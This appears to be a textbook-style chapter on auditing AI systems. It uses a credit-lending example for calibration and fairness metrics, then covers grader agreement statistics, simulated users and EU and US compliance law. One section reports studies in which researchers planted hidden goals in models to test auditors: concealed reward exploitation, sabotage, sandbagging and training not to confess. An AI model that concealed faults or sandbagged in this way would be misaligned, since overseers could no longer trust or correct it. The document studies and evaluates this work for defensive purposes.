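| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 15% | 1,000 | 150 | 120 | 3 points too high |

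The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of loans in each group:

ECE = Σ (loans in group ÷ all loans) × |predicted risk − actual default rate|

The expected calibration error (ECE) here is 2 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the total would have found no error, because the model predicted 300 defaults and 300 happened. Chance alone keeps the ECE above zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Such a model would typically score about 0.7 points with 1,000 loans in each group, and about 3 points with 50. An ECE of 2 points is therefore a warning sign in a large test, but could easily arise by chance in a small one.

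A low ECE does not make a model useful. If the model had given all 3,000 borrowers a risk of 10%, its ECE would be zero, although it could not tell a safe borrower from a risky one. The Brier score captures both calibration and the ability to tell borrowers apart:

Brier score = Σ(*p* − *y*)² ÷ *N*

For each of the *N* loans, *p* is the predicted risk and *y* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.0903, slightly worse than the 0.0900 from predicting 10% for every borrower. It put the groups in the right order but exaggerated the differences between them, which raised the score by more than the correct ordering lowered it. If the lender changed the predictions for the three groups to 8%, 10% and 12%, the score would fall to 0.0897, though the lender would need new loans to confirm the improvement.

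A model can be calibrated overall but not for a subgroup. Suppose it predicts a 10% risk of default for each of 1,000 borrowers, and 100 of them default. If 200 of the borrowers are under 25 and 36 of those default, the default rate is 18% for the young borrowers and 8% for the other 800. The model underestimates the risk for the young borrowers and overestimates it for the rest, and the errors cancel in the overall rate. An auditor will find this only by checking each group separately, and the estimates for smaller groups have wider confidence intervals.

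### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

The lender could require its scores to be calibrated within every group, which is achievable but usually leaves the groups with different error rates. In this example, the model rates applicants as either low risk (5%) or high risk (30%), and these percentages are exactly right in both groups. The lender refuses everyone rated high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
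|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rated low risk | 800 | 400 |
| Rated high risk and refused | 200 | 600 |
| Applicants who would default | 100 | 200 |
| Good payers refused | 140 of 900 (16%) | 420 of 800 (53%) |
| Future defaulters approved | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

A good payer in group B is more than three times as likely to be turned away as one in group A, because 70% of high-risk applicants would have repaid and group B has three times as many high-risk applicants.

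*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a general version of this conflict. Let *m* be a group's default rate, *x* the average score of its good payers and *y* the average score of its defaulters. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its default rate:

(1 − *m*)*x* + *my* = *m*, or *x* = (1 − *y*) × *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so that good payers get the same average score whichever group they belong to, and so do defaulters. If the default rates differ, *m* ÷ (1 − *m*) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the model predicts every default perfectly. All three conditions can therefore hold together only if the default rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This result helps to explain the dispute over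 COMPAS, in which the developer cited calibration and ProPublica cited false positive rates.

Decisions leave more room for compromise than scores do. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) keeps the scores calibrated, equalises error rates in the decisions based on them, and applies this method to COMPAS. In the lending example, the lender could do this by refusing all of group A's high-risk applicants and a random 32% of its low-risk ones, but only a random 81% of group B's high-risk applicants. It would then refuse 42% of good payers and 73% of future defaulters in each group.

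The lender would then turn away low-risk people from group A while lending to high-risk people from group B. It would also refuse about 720 applicants who would have repaid, up from 560, and about 218 who would have defaulted, down from 240. An auditor can calculate these effects but cannot determine from them which kind of equality the lender owes its applicants.

### Graders and agreement by chance

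Most chatbot answers can't be checked against a later outcome, such as whether a loan was repaid, so they have to be judged. Companies often use an automated grader for this, usually another language model. To calibrate the grader, people mark a sample of the same answers.

The share of answers on which the grader and the people agree can be misleading. Suppose a human marker finds 5 harmful answers among 100. A grader that passes everything agrees with the marker 95% of the time and is useless. A better grader flags 10 answers, including 3 of the 5 harmful ones, and agrees only 91% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

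κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) ÷ (1 − *chance agreement*)

Chance agreement depends on how often each marker uses each label. For the better grader, it is 0.05 × 0.10 for "harmful" plus 0.95 × 0.90 for "harmless", or 0.86. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, is then (0.91 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36. For the grader that passes everything, chance agreement is 0.95 and kappa is zero.

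Human markers also disagree with each other, which limits how closely a grader can be expected to match them. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of marks (kappa 0.82). The automated grader agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% of marks (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64). Kappa dropped much more than raw agreement did.

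A grader that performs well on average can still perform poorly on particular criteria or inputs. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared graders with clinical judgements of how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis. A majority vote of three models reached a kappa of 0.74, no better than the best single grader's 0.75. By criterion, the vote's kappa ranged from 0.97 on whether the chatbot failed to refer the user to help to 0.34 on whether it embellished. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a grader whose kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the medical concepts it had to check.

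Correlation is a weaker check than kappa because a grader that marks every answer one point too low still correlates perfectly with the human marks. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 graders passed a correlation test, but only 27 of those also had kappa scores close enough to the level of agreement between humans.

### Correcting a biased grader

A grader's errors distort the final score when most of them go in the same direction. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, or a kappa of about 0.74. It wrongly failed 10.8% of answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%. As a result, the grader marked 62% of the answers correct, while people marked 72% correct.

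An auditor can correct for such a bias with prediction-powered inference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides a free software package that includes this method. The grader marks a large set of answers, and both people and the grader mark a small random sample. The auditor then adds the average difference on the sample (human mark minus grader mark) to the grader's result on the large set. Suppose a grader passes 62% of 1,000 answers. On another 100, which people also mark, it wrongly fails 11 and wrongly passes 1. Adding the 10-point correction gives an estimate of 72%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. With the 100 human marks alone, the margin would be about 9 points, so the biased grader still adds information.

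Arawjo warns researchers never to run statistical tests on uncorrected grader scores, even when the grader agrees closely with people. In simulations, for many measures of agreement, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement was almost perfect. One likely reason is that a very consistent grader with a slight preference, such as for longer answers, produces a small false difference with great precision. Correcting the scores requires enough human marks, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15.

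### Simulated users

Some tests also replace the customer with a language model. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, one model plays a customer who wants to return an order or change a flight, and another acts as the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a company could gain about 9 percentage points by changing the simulated customer, without improving its agent.

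They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To compare them with the simulation, they adapted the ECE, replacing predicted risks with success rates for simulated customers and actual defaults with success rates for real ones. The gap averaged 15.1 points for Americans. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the latter group (39.4% against 50.6%).

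On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of this pattern may arise because the researchers sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs. If the agent fails a task five times partly through bad luck, it will tend to do better on any later attempt.

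A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found the simulation too easy overall. It had 451 people attempt all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave all their details at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. The calibration error was 9.6 points for GPT-4o as a simulator and 8.1 points between groups of people, so on this measure a good simulator came close to the human range, although its style of conversation did not.

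### Caban's survey and thresholds

In *Measurement Without Validity* (August 2026), William Caban, a researcher at the software company Red Hat, examined how 55 papers on evaluating AI agents checked their graders. Twenty-six gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement, another five gave only raw agreement, eleven used a measure that did not suit their design, and two did not state the standard by which they judged the result. Only the remaining eleven had none of these faults.

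The choice of agreement measure depends on the number of markers, the scale they use and whether any marks are missing. Cohen's kappa suits two fixed markers who sort every item into categories, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. Krippendorff's alpha can also be used when marks are missing, or on scales such as 1 to 5, where a one-point disagreement should count for less than a four-point one.

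Caban chose the papers to illustrate known problems, so the proportions do not describe the whole field. Five of the papers had no markers to compare. Three language models repeated Caban's classification, and the four raters agreed well on which measure a paper reported (alpha 0.83) but much less on whether the paper had misused it (0.55). The count of 26 is therefore the most reliable result, while the total of 44 faulty papers depends more on Caban's judgement.

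Caban proposes a minimum alpha for each use of a grader: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for judgements of safety, bias or risk, and 0.80 for decisions about deployment or legal compliance. The lowest figure comes from Krippendorff's guidance, and 0.70 is a round number slightly above it. If kappa and alpha are roughly comparable, the *BLUEX v2* grader is suitable for exploratory work at most. The psychosis graders' joint vote meets the 0.70 threshold on average but falls far below it on embellishment. Caban worries that companies will treat the thresholds as a formality. In one study of mental health answers, three psychiatrists agreed less often than chance would predict. In such cases, Caban advises defining the property better and keeping the threshold unchanged.

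Agreement is also meaningless for graders that apply a fixed rule, because such a rule always agrees with itself. Caban gives the example of a program that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France, which would pass "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. Comparing graders with people can expose such faults. In a study Caban cites, a grader that searched for fixed text had a kappa of only 0.05 with human markers, who had a kappa of 0.84 with each other.

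To combine the separate problems, Caban suggests multiplying three scores between 0 and 1:

*V*(total) ≤ *V*(tasks) × *V*(simulation) × *V*(grading)

If the tasks keep 70% of the valid signal, the simulation 80% and the grading 75%, at most 42% remains. Caban calls the formula a heuristic, not a proved theorem. It assumes the three losses are independent, and it multiplies quantities of different kinds, such as a share of sound tasks and a coefficient of agreement. Errors can also offset one another, for example when a lenient grader makes up for unusually difficult customers.

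Caban could not calculate the total for any of the paper's five benchmark configurations because none had a suitable figure for grading. The other two figures for τ-bench also come from different sets of tasks, one from airline and the other from retail. The formula illustrates how several moderate faults can add up to a serious one, but an auditor should not report its result as a measurement.

### Testing auditors with planted faults

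Auditors can be calibrated much as graders are, using systems whose faults the organisers already know. Researchers train a fault into a model, give the model to auditors who do not know what the fault is, and count how many find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded, and to conceal that goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the goal. This is a detection rate of 75%, but with only four teams the Wilson interval runs from 30% to 95%, and all four examined the same fault.

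Human teams are scarce, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the test. Automated auditors avoid both problems. In July 2025, Anthropic reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that its automated investigator found the same hidden goal in 42% of attempts, and that another agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

AuditBench extends the method to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted one of 14 faults in each copy, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each fault in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 models. An automated auditor, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten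 guesses about its fault. Another language model decided whether any guess was right. The auditor made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the automated auditor | Attempts that identified the fault |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a method that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
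| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |

More tools did not always help the auditor. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false admissions. In other cases the auditor misread the evidence it had. For example, Petri's reports described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and the auditor mistook it for flattery.

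The detection rate also depended heavily on the fault and on how the researchers had planted it, so a single rate for all "hidden faults" would hide large differences. With chat alone, the auditor found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest.

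These figures also don't include a false alarm rate. Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, and the auditor always makes ten guesses, so it would report faults in a sound model too. Without sound models in the test, a reader cannot use the results to work out how strongly a pass suggests that a model is sound.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on five versions of Claude: three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and two harmless ones. An Anthropic researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits had two hours and about 2,100 automatically generated test conversations, and classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's report exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging across conversations obscured clear evidence in individual ones. Five models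 are too few to estimate error rates precisely, and catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a detection rate as low as 44%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which the faults were concealed. A team classified only one of five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three sound ones, and classified two of five correctly after it was allowed to train the models.

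### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. A tool that had models continue documents also worked best on the models trained on documents, which suggests that it partly detected the method of planting.

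The test models may also be too hard to audit. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess their faults, and a model with an accidental fault would not have had that training. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about their own models, which represent a developer who sets out to fool the auditor. The results are therefore a better guide to how the tools compare than to how often an auditor would catch a real fault.

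Planting a fault in a model can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its fault in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it. That rate also had to exceed an ordinary model's by more than 20 percentage points, after allowing for sampling error. Only seven passed. If a model seldom shows its supposed fault, a miss may be due to a flaw in the test rather than the auditor, so organisers should run such a check before they count misses.

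Planting realistic faults is easier in a credit model. A regulator could prepare 20 copies of a lender's files and model, leave ten sound, and give the others ordinary faults, such as defaults missing from the records, monthly incomes entered as yearly ones, or test loans that also appear in the training data. An auditor who caught nine of the ten faulty copies would have a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 98%. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 140 faulty copies.

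The regulator could add old versions of real models whose faults were discovered only after the models had passed an audit. These faults arose naturally and are now known, but the collection would still leave out any faults nobody has found yet.

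## Linking legal duties to measurements

Even a valid and well-calibrated test is no evidence of legal compliance until someone connects its result to a legal duty. A compliance mapping documents this connection by linking the duty to a criterion, the criterion to a measurement, and the measurement to a record, and it names the person responsible. An auditor can follow these links from the statute, and may find duties that nobody has measured, or from the company's test results, and may find impressive figures that have no bearing on any duty.

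### One row for the lender

The lender needs a row for each of its duties, and its accuracy figure belongs in only one of them. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text of the EU AI Act's rule on accuracy. High-risk systems, which include credit models, must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 15 sets no minimum and prescribes no metric. The lender could fill in the row like this:

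| Link | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Duty | Article 15(1): an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the lifecycle |
| Criterion | In every risk band, predicted and actual first-year default rates differ by at most 2.5 percentage points |
| Measurement | A comparison of predictions with repayments, band by band, on loans that the developers did not use for training |
| Record | Logged predictions, the repayment file, the hash of model version 7 and the signed test report |
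| Responsible person | The head of credit risk, who approves the criterion and answers for the result |

An auditor can verify most of this row with little room for dispute, by checking that the hash matches and recalculating the gaps from the loan file. But the lender chose the limit of 2.5 points, which cannot be calculated from the word "appropriate".

The choice can determine the result. In the calibration example, the model predicted default rates of 5%, 10% and 15% for three bands of 1,000 loans each, and the actual rates were 8%, 10% and 12%.

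| Possible criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total defaults within 5% of the number predicted | 300 predicted, 300 actual | Pass |
| Expected calibration error of at most 2.5 points | 2 points | Pass |
| No band more than 2.5 points out | 3 points in two bands | Fail |

Each criterion is a defensible reading of "accurate", and a lender that saw the results before choosing would have two ways to pass.

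The criterion must also specify how to treat sampling error. With 1,000 loans in the lowest band, the 95% confidence interval for the actual default rate runs from about 6.3% to 9.7%, so the true gap could be from 1.3 to 4.7 points. A strict criterion would require the whole interval to lie within the limit. A lenient one would fail the model only if the whole interval lay outside the limit, so this band would pass.

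The Act's preamble narrows the options a little. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, accuracy should be appropriate to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If comparable lenders' models usually came within 1 point of the actual rates, this lender would struggle to defend a limit of 2.5. It would still have to decide which lenders are comparable and whose losses matter most. The model underestimates risk in the 5% band, so the lender loses money there. It overestimates risk in the 15% band, so the lender may turn away people who are safer than it predicts. If the lender sets a single limit for both bands, it treats these harms as equal, an assumption that no metric can test.

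The lender can at least make the judgement open to inspection by recording its reasons for the limit, the alternatives it rejected and the date of the decision. The auditor can then confirm that the lender set the limit before the test and can assess the reasons, although a regulator or court may assess them differently.

Published mappings sometimes skip this step. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, from a German research institute, lists yes-or-no checks, including whether the documentation covers the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A model that was right half the time would pass that check if its documentation included that figure. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define its terms, then links engineering practices directly to parts of the article. For example, it links the use of containers to Article 15(1).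 Containers keep a program's software environment the same from one machine to the next, which helps a system perform consistently, but a bad model would still perform badly.

Article 15 also contains duties that an accuracy test can't check. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort the data it later learns from. The lender's monthly retraining may well fall under this rule, because a model that wrongly refuses a certain kind of applicant never gets the repayment data that would correct it. The lender therefore needs a second row for this duty, and the measurement could be the experiment of lending to 500 people it would normally refuse.

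### What the EU AI Act supplies instead of a number

Where the Act does not set a number, it regulates how a company arrives at one. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures for building and checking their products. In the text that Better Regulation reproduces, this system includes a strategy for regulatory compliance, procedures for managing modifications, and tests before, during and after development at a stated frequency. The lender would therefore have to write down how often it compares predicted with actual defaults, but Article 17 does not specify how close the two must be.

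The quality management duty is lighter for small companies and for banks. Under the Act's text, as published online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system should be proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation. If the lender is a regulated financial institution, the internal governance rules of EU financial services law replace most of the duty, but the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents still apply in full.

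Article 40 gives providers a more concrete route, because those that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. The law firm CMS stresses that the presumption is rebuttable and is not an automatic approval, so authorities can still ask questions. Each cited standard also has an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, so providers don't have to do all of that mapping themselves.

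The presumption applies only to the requirements listed in that annex. A lender that follows a standard on quality management can claim the presumption for Article 17 but not for Article 15. Its model may be inaccurate even though its procedures meet the standard.

Before putting a high-risk system on the market or into service, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment under Article 43. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. For seven of them, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services (which covers credit scoring), the provider must follow "internal control", a procedure that does not involve a notified body, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. A notified body is an outside organisation that a government has designated to assess products. For the eighth area, biometrics, the provider needs a notified body if it has not fully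 applied harmonised standards or if none exist. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment procedure for that kind of product.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes a procedure in which the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. The provider also examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including the one on accuracy, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. The lender would therefore choose the limit of 2.5 points, run the test, judge the result and declare compliance. An authority could challenge the declaration later, but nobody outside the lender would have to look at the row before the model was used to decide on applications.

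### EN 18286 and the postponed deadlines

EN 18286, which sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems, is the only one of the harmonised standards that is ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The standard was voluntary guidance until it was cited in the Official Journal, on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert. A provider that follows it can now claim the presumption for Article 17.

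The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that standards in all the other areas were still under development. The standards bodies received the original request in May 2023 and missed deadlines in April and August 2025. For now, the lender has no harmonised criterion for Article 15.

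The delay is one reason the EU postponed the duties themselves. The Official Journal published the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 24 July 2026. Its recitals also list slow progress by national governments in setting up supervision and conformity assessment, and state that the burden on companies was heavier than expected. The rules for the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

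A finished accuracy standard probably won't set a maximum error rate either, because it has to cover credit models, exam-marking software and tools for screening job applicants, and no single limit would suit them all. It is more likely to prescribe how a provider chooses, measures and reports its metrics. That would stop the lender from picking a criterion after seeing the results, but the lender would still have to decide how much error is acceptable.

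Where standards settle such questions, the judgement is made by a committee, JTC 21, instead of the company. The experts on this joint committee, which drafts the AI standards, come from industry, academia and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not help draft the standards. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in this work. Her request matters to an applicants' association because a technical clause about acceptable error could affect its members as much as the wording of the Act does.

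### The four-fifths rule

American employment law includes a test with a threshold that officials set in advance. Four federal agencies published it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a group's selection rate is below four fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate, enforcement agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage. The rule covers employment decisions such as hiring and promotion, not loans, but the lender's figures can illustrate how it works.

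Suppose 70,000 of the lender's applicants belong to one group and 30,000 to another. The lender approves 46,200 people from the larger group and 13,800 from the smaller one.

larger group: 46,200 ÷ 70,000 = 66%

smaller group: 13,800 ÷ 30,000 = 46%

ratio: 0.46 ÷ 0.66 = 0.70

The lender's ratio is below the 0.8 threshold. To reach it without changing the larger group's approval rate, the lender would have had to approve 15,840 people from the smaller group, 2,040 more than it did. Every auditor with the same decision log will calculate the same ratio, but the ratio alone does not establish whether the lender discriminated unlawfully.

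A ratio below 0.8 may have another explanation. Here are the same decisions divided by how much debt the applicants already had:

| Existing debt | Larger group approved | Smaller group approved |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 42,560 of 56,000 (76%) | 9,120 of 12,000 (76%) |
| High | 3,640 of 14,000 (26%) | 4,680 of 18,000 (26%) |
| All applicants | 46,200 of 70,000 (66%) | 13,800 of 30,000 (46%) |

At each level of debt, the lender approves both groups at the same rate. The ratio of their overall approval rates is 0.70 only because 60% of the smaller group's applicants have high debts, compared with 20% of the larger group's.

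That doesn't clear the lender, because the auditor still has to ask whether debt predicts default well enough to justify its effect, and whether another measure would predict default equally well with a smaller gap between the groups. American employment cases follow similar steps. Once a worker has shown that a practice has an adverse impact, the employer must show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The employer can still lose if it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

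Chance can also put a small employer below the threshold. If it hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. The guidelines therefore give less weight to differences based on small numbers. The lender has 100,000 applicants, so chance can't explain its gap of 20 percentage points.

Passing the test proves just as little. If the lender approved 66% of the larger group and 56% of the smaller one, the ratio would be 0.85, yet 3,000 more people from the smaller group would get loans if the rates were equal. Under the guidelines, such a difference can still amount to adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. With approval rates of 98% and 90%, the lender would pass with a ratio of 0.92, although it refused applicants from the smaller group five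 times as often. If the lender's advertising discouraged people in the smaller group from applying, the figures would not include them.

A selection process can produce balanced results overall even when one of its steps is unfair. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 US Supreme Court case, a state agency used a written exam as the first stage of promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, so its final figures passed the four-fifths test. The court held that the final figures were no defence against the claims of Black candidates who had failed the exam.

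The threshold is most useful for deciding when to look more closely. It is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, which is also why New York City could build its hiring software law around similar ratios. The threshold's practical effect depends on enforcement, though, and an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to claims based on unequal outcomes alone.

### Auditing the developer's procedures in Illinois

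Some legislators avoid choosing a number by having auditors check procedures. Illinois did so with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The audit duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets these conditions, whichever is later.

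Each year the developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and assesses its internal controls. The report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law;
- each deviation, with an explanation, if it has not;
- recommendations for improvement.

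Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can enforce the law in court. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the law creates no right for private individuals to sue.

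The developer writes much of the text that the auditor checks it against. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must state the thresholds, which the developer sets, at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous.

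Suppose one developer sets a strict threshold for help with biological weapons, but releases a model a week before finishing the tests its framework requires. Another sets a lax threshold and follows it exactly. The auditor would report a deviation at the stricter company and none at the other, whose model may be more dangerous. Publishing the frameworks offers some protection, because outside experts can read them and criticise the lax one. An annual audit also shows whether staff follow the framework, which those experts cannot tell from the published text.

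The word "substantially" leaves another judgement to the auditor. If a developer reported nine serious incidents on time and one a week late, two competent auditors could disagree about whether it had substantially complied. The requirement to explain deviations lets a reader who disagrees with the overall verdict still see what went wrong.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, imposes similar duties, but as the law firm Cooley notes, neither it nor New York's law requires an independent audit of a developer's compliance. The three laws have much else in common, including published frameworks, transparency reports and enforcement by the state attorney general.

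| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes a safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Independent auditor checks compliance | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind California's law. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. Scott Singer and his co-writers expect the disclosures to help legislators write better rules later, but think California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Until it does, anyone reading a company's framework in California must rely on the company's word and whatever checks the state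 can manage. From 2028, readers in Illinois will also have an outsider's findings on whether the company kept to its framework.

### Duties that the usual tests do not measure

A compliance mapping can also include duties that no measurement covers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) looks for such gaps in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which lists the abilities and tendencies that developers should examine when they assess the most serious risks. The abilities include offensive hacking and knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The tendencies include discriminatory bias and hallucination (making things up). The paper checks which of these the industry's usual benchmarks could test.

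Researchers reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the developers used, and selected five. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts, to find out whether recent tests did better.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 academic subjects | 115,700 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 |
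| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 |
| Big Bench Hard | Varied difficult tasks | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 790 |

A language model sorted all 194,955 questions into the code's categories, and Prandi and colleagues had human experts label a sample of 597 to check the sorting. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, which left about 7% for all the other categories. No question tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own, which are the abilities that matter most for keeping a system under human control.

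The zero applies only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, which have some bearing on whether a model could do AI research. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor way to find out whether a model can copy itself to another computer. By the time the study appeared in August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had published RepliBench, a set of tasks that a model would have to master to replicate itself, and the nonprofit METR had published RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on research tasks. A developer could use specialised tests like these to fill the empty rows.

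The study is therefore strong evidence that a developer reporting excellent scores on all six benchmarks has shown almost nothing about the risk of losing control of its model. Questions on that subject would not be enough either, because matching a question to a subject doesn't establish whether the test is valid or whether a given score is safe. For these rows, too, developers lack an official criterion. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Commission points developers to the code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

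### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds

When there is no agreed criterion for judging a company's AI system, the company may instead offer a certificate for how it manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its use of AI. Outside bodies certify organisations that meet the standard.

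The best argument for the certificate is that many failures begin with poor management. If nobody at the lender is responsible for checking the credit bureau's data, a switch from yearly to monthly income could go unnoticed for weeks. A certification auditor who asked who was responsible for that check would expose the gap without testing the model. The certificate also gives a buyer with no access to the supplier's systems some outside evidence about how the supplier works. In a compliance mapping, it mainly supports the duties to keep the record and appoint the responsible person, since a certified company should be able to show that it has done both.

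A management system certificate is much better evidence that a lender follows its procedures than that its criterion and measurement are sound. An auditor can find that the lender has a procedure for setting accuracy limits and follows it, even though the resulting limit is far too loose. The organisation also defines the scope of its management system, so a certificate may cover one department and leave out the one that runs the credit model. A reader should check the certificate's scope and date before relying on it.

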